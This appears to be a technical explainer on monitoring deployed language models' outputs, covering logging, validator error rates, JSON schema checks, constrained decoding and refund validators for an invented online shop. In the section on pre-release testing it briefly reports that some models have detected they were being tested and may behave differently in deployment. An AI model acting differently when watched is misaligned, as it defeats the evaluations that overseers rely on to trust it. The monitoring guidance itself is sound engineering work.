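# Monitoring deployed language models for toxicity, coherence and format errors, and what automated output checks miss

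## What output monitoring is and the terms it uses

Output monitoring is the automatic checking of what a language model writes once real users depend on it. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Companies that build products on these models typically reach them through an endpoint, which is the address where an application sends prompts to a deployed model and receives its outputs. Before or after an output reaches the user, the company can check whether it has the format that the rest of the software expects, whether it is abusive, and whether it is readable and on topic. The company can also test whether a whole day's outputs, taken together, differ from last week's.

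An invented example will serve throughout. An online shop runs a support assistant that gives 100,000 responses a day, a little more than one a second. Each response is a JSON object, that is, text laid out as named fields so that other software can read it:

```json
{
  "reply": "I'm sorry the kettle arrived broken. I have refunded the full price.",
  "order_id": "48213",
  "action": "refund",
  "refund_amount": 34.90
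}
```

The field `action can take the values none, refund or escalate, and escalate passes the conversation to a member of staff. The customer sees only the reply, while the shop's software acts on the other three fields, so a response can read well and still refund the wrong amount. Reading every response by hand is not feasible, because someone who spent 30 seconds on each would get through 960 in an eight-hour day, and the shop would need more than a hundred readers.

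### What the application logs

Checking starts from a record of each call to the model. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own activity, lists fields for these records in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Each call produces a "span", a record with a start and end time. A span can include the name of the model the application requested, the limit on output length, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. It can also include the name of the model that answered, an identifier for the response, the reason the model stopped, the number of input and output tokens, and the type of any error.

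Some of these fields matter more than they seem to. The list's example of a requested model is "gpt-4", a general name, while its example of the model that answered is "gpt-4-0613", a dated version. If the shop logs only the general name, it cannot tell later whether a change in its answers coincided with a change of version. The stop reason shows whether the model finished its response or reached the length limit, and a JSON object cut off at the limit will usually lack its closing bracket. The shop would also want to log the version of its own instructions to the model, since its staff will edit those more often than anything else.

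OpenTelemetry makes recording the prompt and output text opt-in and warns that both are likely to contain personal data. A company that keeps the default has timings and token counts for every call, but no text to review when a customer complains. It can run its checks when the model responds and store only the results, but then it can't re-examine the output later. Alternatively, it can store the text with names and addresses filtered out.

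### Why a healthy service can give worse answers

Operators of ordinary software monitor whether a service is up, how fast it responds and how often it returns an error. These measurements do not cover the content of an answer. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a machine learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while their relevance or safety deteriorates. This can happen without any change to the code, because the system's behaviour also depends on what the model has learned, the data it receives and how people use it. A failure of this kind, which triggers no software error, is called a silent failure.

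If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the assistant's instructions, the assistant will still respond politely, within a second and in valid JSON, but it will tell customers they have 30 days to return an item.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report separates operational monitoring, which checks whether the infrastructure provides consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. Output checks belong mostly to functionality monitoring, with some overlap into the report's "human factors" category, which includes the quality of outputs as people experience them. An output check detects a symptom at the endpoint, but as Naveed and colleagues note,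 the fault may lie upstream in the data or downstream in the application.

### Blocking and counting

A validator is code or a model that checks one output and returns a pass, a fail or a score. How to act on that result is a separate decision. A shop, for example, can block a failing response and show the customer a stock message, or let the response through and count the failure.

Vendors let developers choose whether a check blocks content or only reports it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes three settings: block the content, mask it (for personal data only), or detect, which takes no action and returns what the filter found. Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API* has an "inspect only" mode and an "inspect and block" mode, with blocking as the default. In Microsoft's documentation for a check on unsupported statements, results in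 both modes contain "detected: true", and the "filtered" value (true or false) shows which action was taken. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduces a newer interface whose checks only detect and return numeric scores, so the developer sets a threshold and chooses whether the application should block, pass, retry or log.

A validator that blocks responses has to finish before the customer sees anything, so its running time adds to the wait, and each good answer it wrongly flags is withheld. A validator that only counts bad responses can run an hour later, on a sample, with a slower and more careful model, but it can't stop those responses from reaching customers. A shop that adds a new validator would do well to count first, read what the validator flags, and switch on blocking only when the mistakes look tolerable. AWS recommends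 its detect setting for this kind of trial. Once blocking is on, the log should keep the original response alongside the stock message that replaced it. Otherwise the daily figures for abusive replies will leave out the ones that were blocked.

### One output and thousands of outputs

A distribution shift is a change in the statistical pattern of inputs or outputs between two periods. For example, refunds might rise from 4% of the shop's responses to 9% within a week. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with any single refund, such as 20 pounds for a late parcel, so only a test on many outputs can find this kind of change.

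Such a test cannot show whether any single response is acceptable. It can also miss a serious failure, since one threatening reply among 100,000 would barely change any daily average. A shift can be harmless, as when a courier strike increases refunds while the assistant is working correctly. Naveed and colleagues point out that detecting a shift does not establish its cause or consequences, and that a stable distribution does not guarantee correct answers.

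### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Before release, the shop can send the assistant a few thousand prompts with known answers and fix any failures. Rao and colleagues give several reasons why this is not enough. Controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A model can also respond differently to the same prompt on two occasions, so passing a test does not guarantee that it will answer correctly later. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in deployment.

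Monitoring after release checks a model's responses to real customer questions, for which nobody has written correct answers in advance. Participants in the NIST workshops, which drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, named the shortage of high-quality reference answers as a barrier. They also reported trouble establishing baselines and deciding how large a deviation should trigger a review. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

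### How to count a validator's mistakes

Many validators return a score, and the operator picks a threshold, the score above which the validator flags an output. At any threshold, the validator can flag acceptable outputs or miss bad ones. To measure how often each mistake happens, the operator needs people to read a random sample of outputs and decide which are bad, without looking at the scores.

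Say the shop has a validator that scores how likely it is that a reply leaves the customer's question unanswered, with the threshold at 0.7. Staff read 1,000 responses and find 100 that do leave the question unanswered. These counts are invented, like the shop:

| | Bad | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

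Five quantities come out of this table, and they differ mainly in what stands under the fraction line.

- Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are bad: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of bad outputs that the validator flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The miss rate is the share of bad outputs that it does not flag: 20 of 100, or 20%. It always equals one minus recall.
- The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
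- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad: 80 of 125, or 64%.

The false alarm rate is different from the share of flags that are wrong, though people often confuse the two. In this example, the false alarm rate is 5%, but 36% of the flagged responses are fine. Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the validator, and it falls steeply when bad outputs are rare, as the section on alarms shows.

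Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more bad responses. At 0.9, the same validator might flag 60 of the bad responses and only 9 of the acceptable ones. The false alarm rate drops to 1% and precision rises to 87%, but the miss rate doubles to 40%. The better threshold depends on how the shop uses the flags. If it blocks flagged responses, it may prefer the higher threshold, because each false alarm keeps an acceptable answer from a customer. The lower threshold is probably better if flagged responses go into a queue that staff read when they have time.

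The "Not flagged" row of the table takes the most work to fill in. If staff read only the 125 flagged responses, they can calculate the precision but will miss the 20 bad responses among the other 875. This is why Naveed and colleagues recommend reviewing a sample of unflagged cases too. Staff also need a clear definition of "bad" for each validator, because a reply can answer the question fully and still be rude.

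### How much evidence there is that monitoring works

Few publications report these rates measured on live traffic, which would help someone choosing a monitoring tool. Naveed and colleagues searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 results of a web search, then followed citations from what they had found. They started with 7,186 hits and ended with 94 sources on monitoring machine learning in production. Of these, 37 are academic publications and 57 are "gray literature", which includes vendors' websites, preprints, a blog and a technical report. Across both groups, 78 sources present an approach or a tool, and the other 16 report on practitioners' experience.

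Of those 78 sources, 45 contain no formal evaluation, and 42 of the 45 are gray literature. Another 24 report tests run offline or under controlled conditions. Only the remaining nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

The evidence is weaker for generative AI, which includes language models. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 46 are gray literature. That label includes preprints that report real experiments, so the number of tool websites, 33 of the 50, is more informative. At most five of the review's nine live evaluations can concern generative AI, because eight of the nine appeared in academic publications and only four of the review's academic publications cover it.

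The websites give adoption figures instead. The review cites one vendor that claims more than 4,000 teams as users and another that reports monitoring over 10 billion model calls. These figures may well be accurate, but a buyer cannot derive a miss rate from them.

The review is more informative on what the tools watch. For generative systems they concentrate on:

- the quality of generated text, which the review defines as faithfulness, relevance, correctness and coherence;
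- safety, meaning harmful, adversarial or policy-violating behaviour;
- the steps that an agent takes, an agent being a model that carries out a task by calling other software;
- the quality of the documents that a system retrieves before it answers;
- operational measures such as speed and cost.

The usual tool for checking text quality is an LLM judge, a general language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. Safety monitoring uses a wider range of methods, including trained classifiers, fixed rules and human review. In the view of Naveed and colleagues, LLM judges have been weakly evaluated for reliability across models, subject areas and changing conditions, and for agreement with users and experts.

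Coherence and toxicity are thus clearly among the monitored properties, but output format is not on the review's list of fifteen. Format comes up only through a technique, writing schemas and rules that data or outputs must satisfy. The review lists shifts in language model outputs as an open problem, because most methods for detecting shifts address structured data such as tables of numbers.

The search behind these counts excluded vendors' pages whose terms restrict research use or comparison with competitors, so some commercial tools are missing. It also excluded methods tested only in benchmarks or simulations, with no sign of use by practitioners. The counts therefore show a shortage of evidence from working systems. A toxicity classifier can have a long record of results on public test sets and still have no published miss rate from a deployment like the shop's.

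## Checking that outputs have the required format

The shop's software can act on a response only if it finds the four fields it expects. A format check is quick and needs no model, and it leaves nothing to judgement. It relies on a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values an output must have. JSON Schema is the usual language for writing one, and the invented shop's version is short:

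```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reply": {"type": "string"},
    "order_id": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "action": {"enum": ["none", "refund", "escalate"]},
    "refund_amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0}
  },
  "required": ["reply", "order_id", "action", "refund_amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

All four fields must be present, and the last line rules out any others. The order number can be null because some customers write before ordering anything. An output that the software cannot parse, or that does not fit this description, is a schema violation.

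### The check step by step

Format checking starts with the logged stop reason, before the text itself. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the values its endpoint returns, including `end_turn` for a normal finish, `max_tokens` for the length limit, and `refusal`. A refusal has HTTP status 200, the code for success, so it doesn't appear on a dashboard of server errors.

The software then parses the text as JSON. An empty response fails here even if its stop reason looks normal, and Anthropic says its models sometimes return such responses. If parsing succeeds, a validator compares the object with the schema. Finally, the application records the result and the reason for any failure.

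Three invented outputs fail at different points. The first reached the length limit:

```text
{"reply": "I'm sorry the kettle arrived broken. I have refunded the full price.", "order_id": "48213", "action": "ref
```

In the second, the model has wrapped a correct object in the marks that Markdown uses for code, and the parser stops at the first character:

````text
```json
{"reply": "Your parcel is due on Friday.", "order_id": "51877", "action": "none", "refund_amount": 0}
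```
````

The third parses and reads well, but it has no refund amount:

```json
{"reply": "I have refunded the kettle.", "order_id": "48213", "action": "refund"}
```

A log that records only "fail" for all three isn't much help, because each needs a different fix. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) uses separate error classes for invalid JSON, schema violations and valid objects with wrong answers, though detecting the last class requires a different kind of validator. The shop would also want to log which field failed and the schema version. If `refund_amount` goes missing 70 times in the hour after someone edits the assistant's instructions, the edit is probably the cause.

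Recent models still sometimes fail this check. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4 returned a valid object 99.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 93.9%. Most of the schemas were more deeply nested than the shop's, so the shop would probably see higher rates.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding prevents most format errors during generation. Software called a grammar engine turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which characters may follow which. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the loop that follows:

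1. The engine updates its position in the grammar from the text so far.
2. It works out which tokens could legally come next and builds a mask that excludes the rest.
3. The model computes its usual scores for every token, and the mask removes the illegal ones.
4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and starts again, until the model produces the token that ends the response.

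Suppose each word is one token, and the shop's model has just written `"action": "` and gives "refund" a probability of 50%, "return" 30% and "escalate" 20%. "Return" is not an allowed value, so the mask sets its probability to zero. Dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.7, gives "refund" 71% and "escalate" 29%.

This scheme would prevent the second and third broken outputs, because the first character has to be an opening bracket and the closing bracket stays masked until all four fields are present. The cut-off output could still occur, since the grammar doesn't affect the length limit.

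The mask checks only whether the next token is allowed, which can lead a model to write text it otherwise would not. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model is about to answer "89,000" but the schema allows only digits. Because the comma is blocked, the model might write a zero in its place and end up with "890000".

Before providers offered this, developers relied on prompting and retries, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*. In OpenAI's own tests with complex schemas, a 2024 model with the new feature matched the schema every time, while an older GPT-4 model did so less than 40% of the time. Google's *Structured outputs* describes a similar feature for Gemini. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the company's older "JSON mode" ensures valid JSON, but only Structured Outputs ensures that the JSON fits the schema. JSON mode would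 therefore allow the output with the missing refund amount.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists three cases in which an output may not match the schema. A refusal takes precedence over the format, a response can reach the token limit, and a value from a fixed list can come back with different capitalization. Nothing in the response marks the third case, so Anthropic advises ignoring capitalization when comparing such values.

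Some schema features are also unsupported. Anthropic's endpoint rejects numerical limits such as `minimum` with an error, and the shop's schema contains one. Most of Anthropic's client libraries work around this by removing the limit from the schema they send and adding it to the field's description as a hint. Some of them then check the response against the original schema. If a developer deletes `minimum` and adds no check, the error goes away, but a refund of minus 34.90 becomes a valid output.

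Support varies a good deal between engines. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six engines on most of them. For each engine they measured the share of schemas for which it produced a valid output. These are their results for three of the collections:

| Engine | Function calls | 30–100 fields | 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
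| Llamacpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% |

The sixth engine, Google's Gemini, reached 86% on function calls and supported under 1% of the larger schemas. The commercial services ran their own models, while the other results came from a small Llama model, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

OpenAI's figures are low mostly because it refused many schemas. It accepted 13% of the middle group and produced valid output for 92% of those. XGrammar accepted 79% and produced valid output for 66% of those. A refused schema is less of a problem for an operator because it shows up on the first call, whereas an engine that accepts a schema and ignores one of its rules gives no warning. On an official test suite with 45 categories of schema feature, XGrammar let through invalid objects in 38 categories and Guidance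 in one. These results date from January 2025, and the engines have probably changed since. The benchmark is also hosted in the Guidance project's code repository, and Guidance scored best. The engines differ little in the function-call column, which is the closest to the shop's case.

The guarantee can also change even if the shop changes nothing. In October 2026, active threads on OpenAI's developer forum had titles about endless newlines in outputs and about the service rejecting schemas it used to accept. These are users' reports, but they are consistent with how schema enforcement works. JSON allows blank space between fields, so a mask can permit newlines until the response hits its limit. It therefore makes sense to run an ordinary validator on every output even when the provider enforces the schema.

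### The dispute over answer quality

In 2024, format rules seemed to make models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON and other formats on several models of the time. Accuracy on reasoning tasks fell under format rules, and stricter rules generally lowered it further. Parsing errors did not explain the loss. On one task, Llama 3 8B's accuracy dropped 38 percentage points, although only 0.15% of its JSON outputs failed to parse. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list, JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

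The order of the output fields in one task weakens the study's general claim. When the task was to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it produced an answer before any reasoning. Geng and colleagues report that Will Kurt replied the same year that poor prompts and badly designed schemas had caused the decline. They reran three of the reasoning tasks on Llama 3.1 8B using Kurt's prompts, with the reasoning field first. Accuracy with constrained decoding was equal to or slightly higher than accuracy without it on all three. On school mathematics problems, for example, accuracy was 80.1% without constraints and between 81.6% and 83.8% with them.

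In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated two possible causes of the loss: requesting a format in the prompt and masking tokens. Their six open-weight models averaged 61.5% on reasoning tasks in free text. Requesting a format lowered the average to 57.3%, and adding masking lowered it to 55.7%, so most of the loss came from the request. This helps reconcile the earlier results, because a test that only switches masking on and off will miss most of the effect.

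Three of the four commercial models in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no performance when asked for a specific format. The one serious exception was GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score, which fell by 59 points when the researchers enforced an XML grammar, because the model filled the answer field with placeholder text. It did not have this problem with JSON.

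Masking itself seems to do more harm in very small models. Ray had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid JSON with or without schema enforcement, so a format dashboard would have shown no failures in either condition. But enforcing the schema reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a half-hour meeting. This result comes from one model on one artificial task, and another small model in the study gave better answers under constraints.

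*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) found a milder version of the same trade-off across 22 open-weight models that extracted data from emails. Enforcing the schema in addition to describing it in the prompt cut outright failures from 1,597 to 18. Wrong or superfluous values rose from 14,171 to 20,652, though part of this rise is expected because an output that fails to parse has no values to count. The number of perfect outputs fell from 7,791 to 7,646.

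Enforcing the output format seems to pose little risk to answer quality for a shop that uses a current commercial model and a format with four fields. A company that runs a small model on its own hardware should compare answers with and without enforcement before relying on it.

When requiring a format makes answers worse, letting the model reason before it formats recovers most of the loss. Lee and colleagues tested a second call that only reformats a free-text answer. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but used about twice as many tokens. Letting the model think before its final answer improved 43 and worsened 11. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Structured outputs* states that the grammar enforcing the format does not apply to this thinking. An older method, adding a field to the schema that asks for step-by-step reasoning, may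 now trigger a refusal from Anthropic's models.

### What to do with a failed output

**Repair** is the response that takes the least work. A few lines of code can strip the code marks from the second broken output, and Tenckhoff and colleagues used a similar method to extract JSON from surrounding text. Repair is safe when it changes only the text around the data, but dangerous when the output was cut off. If the text stops at `"refund_amount": 3`, adding a bracket produces a valid object that refunds 3 pounds instead of 34.90. A second model can also do the repair. Tam and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku reformat outputs that failed to parse, and scores improved for JSON and YAML. This requires another call, and the second model may alter the content.

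**Retrying** suits missing fields, but it requires a second full call and makes the customer wait about twice as long. If the first response was truncated, the retry needs a higher length limit, or it is likely to stop at the same place. As Ray notes, a valid object with a wrong answer doesn't trigger a retry. The shop must also hold back the refund until validation has passed, or a retry could pay the customer twice.

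**Falling back** to another model is Anthropic's advice for most refusals. The shop then has to maintain and test a second model.

**Refusing** here means giving up on the output, sending a stock message and handing the case to staff. At five minutes each, 60 handovers a day take five hours. That is a lot of staff time per case, but no customer gets a wrong refund as a result.

### Why first attempts need their own count

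Suppose that 400 of the shop's 100,000 daily outputs fail at first. The shop strips code marks, retries truncated outputs and schema violations once, and sends refusals to staff. Sixty outputs still have no usable format. All these figures are invented:

| Reason | First attempt | After repair or retry |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | 90 | 28 |
| Refused | 20 | 20 |
| Not parseable | 210 | 2 |
| Schema violation | 80 | 10 |
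| Total | 400 | 60 |

The first-attempt failure rate is 0.4% and the final rate is 0.06%. If retries failed at the same rate as first attempts, we would expect less than one failure among the 170 retried outputs. But 38 fail again, so certain prompts must be causing repeated failures, perhaps questions about very long orders.

Suppose the model starts to wrap its answers in code marks more often, for instance after an update by the provider. Unparseable outputs rise from 210 to 610, and the repair code fixes all but six. First-attempt failures double from 400 to 800, while final failures rise only from 60 to 64. If failures are independent, a daily count of 400 varies by only about 20 by chance, so the rise to 800 is clearly a real change. A count of 60 varies by about 8, so the rise to 64 is within normal daily variation.

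A shop that logs only the final result would miss this change, and its repair code handles only the patterns its author thought of. If the model next adds a sentence after the closing marks, several hundred outputs a day could suddenly fail. To notice such changes early, the shop needs to log every attempt with its number, the reason for any failure and an identifier that links attempts at the same request. Client libraries that retry automatically can hide the first attempt, so the shop should record it before the library retries.

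## Writing validators for values that a schema cannot check

A customer of the invented shop writes that the teapot from order 52006 arrived cracked. The teapot cost 18.00, and the assistant responds:

```json
{
  "reply": "I'm sorry about the teapot. I have refunded it in full.",
  "order_id": "52006",
  "action": "refund",
  "refund_amount": 180.00
}
```

All four fields are present with allowed values, so the response fits the schema, but the shop's software would pay out ten times the price. A validator that compares the amount with the customer's payment would stop the overpayment.

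The same customer has another order, 52011, for a tray that also cost 18.00. Suppose the assistant gets the amount right but writes the tray's order number. The response fits the schema and matches the payment record, because the order exists, belongs to this customer and cost 18.00. The customer gets the right sum, but the shop's records now show a refund for the tray and none for the teapot. The customer could claim for the teapot again, and if the tray later breaks, the software will reject a refund for it.

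### How often valid objects contain wrong values

The Structured Output Benchmark measures correct values as well as valid format. Singh and colleagues compared each value in the correct answer with the model's value and counted exact matches:

value accuracy = values that match exactly ÷ values in the correct answer

In the worked example, the correct answer gives a film director's name, the nationality "American" and the fact that he is dead. A model that writes "United States" for the nationality scores 67% because two of its three values are right. An output that cannot be parsed or violates the schema scores zero, and list items in the wrong order count as wrong. The averages give more weight to records with complex schemas.

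The models received every source as text. Singh and colleagues converted scanned documents to text beforehand and used human transcripts of meetings, so the scores exclude errors in reading images or recognising speech. These are the results of the model with the highest value accuracy on each type of source:

| Source | Records | Best model | Value accuracy | With partial credit | Valid objects | Wholly correct objects |
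|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 88.4% | 97.2% | 52.6% |
| Images | 209 | Gemma 4 31B | 67.2% | 83.7% | 99.5% | 11.3% |
| Audio | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 46.4% | 86.0% | under 1% |

On text, 19 of the 21 models produced valid objects more than 94% of the time. GPT-5.4 reached 99.97%, but fewer than half of its objects were completely correct. Pass rates were lower and more varied on images (75% to 99.5%) and audio (54% to 99%).

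Exact matching overstates the number of errors. In one meeting record, the correct answer was "December 1st" and a model wrote "First of December", which counted as an error. On audio, the partial-credit score, which gives credit for shared words, is nearly twice the exact score, so differences in wording probably explain much of the low exact score there. Other mismatches were real errors, such as a model writing "25 to 35" when the meeting had discussed a target market aged "15 to 35 years".

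Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their text records still contain mistakes. They switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it, so some models might do better with it on. Their employer, JigsawStack, has its own model in the ranking, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall.

LLMStructBench shows a similar gap on simpler material. Tenckhoff and colleagues used 995 synthetic emails, such as requests for sick leave or IT support, each with five to ten values to extract. The two best models, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, made at least one mistake in 473 and 478 emails respectively, and more than 96% of the emails with mistakes had a wrong value. These counts include harmless mismatches, because the support emails have a field describing the problem, and two correct descriptions may well differ in wording. With partial credit for similar text, both models scored 0.96 out of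 1.

### Valid orders that a restaurant should refuse

Wrong answers are easier to identify in fields with a short list of possible values. For *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) built OrderBench, a set of 300 synthetic restaurant orders for a seven-item menu. A model had to turn each order into an object with items, sizes, quantities, changes to the dish, and the customer's allergies or diet. The model also had to accept the order, ask for clarification, or reject it as unsafe.

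Li ran four open models on every order in two modes. The prompt contained the schema in both modes, and the provider also enforced it in the second. An object counts as correct only if its decision, items and constraints all match the reference exactly. An unsafe acceptance is an accepted order with an item that is unavailable or conflicts with the customer's allergy or diet.

| Model | Schema enforced | Valid | Correct | Unsafe acceptance |
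|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | No | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | No | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | Yes | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 91.7% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

With the schema enforced, all four models would look identical on a format dashboard. Yet Gemma accepted at least 117 of the 120 orders it should have questioned or rejected, a figure calculated from Li's results by category.

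The strongest model's failures were milder than you would expect from its 81% score. With the schema enforced, it failed on 56 orders, but it made the wrong decision on only four and accepted nothing unsafe. Dietary conflicts accounted for 19 failures, the most of any category. In at least 15 of those, the model was right not to accept the order but recorded the items or the customer's constraints incorrectly.

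Two of Li's examples show what a validator would need. One customer wrote, "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries," and Qwen3 accepted fries with cheese sauce. A validator could catch this with a menu that lists allergens, provided the model recorded the allergy. Another customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and Qwen3 ordered avocado on both. Both bowls are on the menu and avocado is a permitted addition, so a validator could catch the mistake only by comparing the order with the customer's words.

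Li used synthetic single-message orders, one prompt and one provider, and therefore warns against reading the rates as estimates for a real restaurant. The study did not include any of the leading commercial models. Software should not carry out a transaction just because the object fits the schema, and this advice probably holds for stronger models too, because it takes little effort to follow.

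### Rules within the response

The cheapest validators need only the response itself. A range rule limits a single value, and a cross-field rule compares two or more fields. The invented shop might write four:

- A refund must have an order number and an amount above zero.
- If the action is `none` or `escalate`, the amount must be zero.
- A refund above 500 goes to a member of staff.
- If the reply mentions a refund amount, it must equal `refund_amount`.

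JSON Schema can express the first three rules if the provider accepts numerical limits, but it cannot compare numbers in different fields. Writing all four rules in ordinary code avoids both problems.

The refund of 180.00 passes every rule because it has an order number, it is below 500, and the reply does not mention an amount. If the reply had promised "18.00", the fourth rule would have caught the error. The shop could lower the limit to 100, but then every refund on an expensive coffee machine would go to staff, while a refund of 90.00 on a 9.00 mug would still get through.

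### Looking values up in a trusted record

The shop's order database contains the price, and the model cannot alter it. A validator can look up the order and compare:

```python
def check_refund(response, customer_id, orders):
    if response["action"] != "refund":
        return "pass"
    order = orders.get(response["order_id"])
    if order is None:
        return "fail: no such order"
    if order["customer_id"] != customer_id:
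        return "fail: another customer's order"
    pence = round(response["refund_amount"] * 100)
    if pence > order["paid"] - order["refunded"]:
        return "fail: more than is left to refund"
    return "pass"
```

The customer paid 1,800 pence for the teapot and has had no refund, so a refund request for 18,000 pence fails. The customer's identity has to come from the login, not the model's output, because otherwise the model could pass the check by pairing a stranger's order number with the matching customer number. Subtracting earlier refunds prevents the shop from refunding the same teapot twice.

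This check takes milliseconds, so the shop can run it on every refund. It also needs a rule for when the database is down. Li recommends that such systems "fail closed", meaning they do not act if the check itself fails. For safety-critical fields, Li prefers to ask the customer rather than repair the value automatically.

The refund on the tray's order passes every check in this function. To catch it, the shop has to compare the response with what the customer wrote.

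### Comparing with the source text

A simple version looks up the items in the chosen order and searches the customer's messages for their names. Order 52011 contains a tray, the customer wrote "teapot", and the validator flags the mismatch. This needs no model, but it flags correct orders too when the customer writes "the pot" or "it arrived cracked".

Numbers are easier to compare than names. If the reply says a customer has 30 days to return an item, a validator can search the shop's returns policy for "30 days". The policy has to be current, or the validator could accept an outdated number. Accidental matches are also a problem in long sources. The meeting transcripts in the Structured Output Benchmark average about 7,400 tokens, so an incorrect "25" in the model's output could easily match an unrelated "25" in the transcript. Searching only the relevant passage reduces these matches,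 but the validator has to find that passage first.

Converting dates, currencies and units to a standard form before comparing them removes many false alarms. For example, "December 1st" and "First of December" both become 12-01. The benchmark's example of an invented "American" before "country music artist" is harder to catch because the word is plausible and involves no number.

### Asking a second model

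A second model can handle the customer who writes "the pot", but this is the most expensive check. The obvious choice is an LLM judge, which reads the conversation and the response and decides whether they agree.

For the teapot, a narrower question may work better. The shop gives a second model the customer's messages and a list of their orders, but not the assistant's response, and asks which order the complaint is about. Ordinary code then compares the answer with `order_id`. The second model can still make mistakes, but the first model's answer can't bias it. The shop should also let the second model answer "unclear", because a customer with two cracked teapots may not have said which one they mean.

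A validator that calls a second model also needs to check the format of that model's output. An example in Guardrails AI's *Custom Validators* prompts GPT-4o to rate a text from 0 to 100 and converts the answer to an integer without checking it first. If the model adds a word of explanation, the conversion fails and the validator crashes.

To save money, the shop could send the second model only the refunds that the item-name check flags, but it would then miss the wrong orders that pass this check.

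### How Guardrails AI runs a validator

Guardrails AI is an open-source Python framework for checking model inputs and outputs. A developer writes a validator as a function, or as a class if it needs settings such as a threshold, and registers it under a name. The framework passes the validator the output and a dictionary of extra information, and the validator returns `PassResult`, or `FailResult` with an error message.

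The dictionary, which Guardrails AI's *Validators* calls runtime metadata, makes look-ups possible. One of the framework's own validators compares a summary with files passed in through this dictionary. The shop would pass in the customer's identity and orders the same way.

The developer also chooses what follows a failure. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* lists these options, among others:

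| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| `REASK` | Sends the error message to the model and asks for a new output |
| `FIX` | Replaces the value with a corrected one that the validator supplies |
| `FILTER` | Removes the field that failed and keeps the rest |
| `REFRAIN` | Returns nothing |
| `NOOP` | Returns the output unchanged and logs the failure |
| `EXCEPTION` | Raises an error in the application |

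`FIX` is risky for amounts of money. In Guardrails AI's example, a validator for rude words turns "damn you!" into "you!", which is still hostile. A refund validator that cut 180.00 down to the order's 18.00 would produce a plausible number without checking whether the customer was owed a refund. `FILTER` could leave the software with a refund that has no amount. `EXCEPTION` suits the shop better, provided its code catches the error and hands the case to staff. `REASK` is convenient for small slips, but repeated attempts give a wrong output more chances to pass.

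According to Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0*, validators are now ordinary Python packages, and the servers that ran some of their models for users were to shut down on August 6, 2026. Harvey (2026), which makes AI agents for legal work, announced in September that it had acquired Guardrails AI and that the team would join its product organisation. Developers who adopt the framework should probably keep their validation logic in plain functions that they could move elsewhere.

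### What cloud monitoring services can run

The big cloud services also accept custom checks, but they mostly run them on logged responses, and by then the customer may already have the teapot refund. The shop's own application should therefore do the look-up before it issues the refund.

Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a loop that samples recent records, scores them and writes the results to the monitoring dashboard, typically every ten minutes. A custom check on the same platform can be a Python function or an LLM judge. Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* says the same check can run unchanged in tests and on live traffic. Checks written in code add no cost, but customers pay for an LLM judge's model calls.

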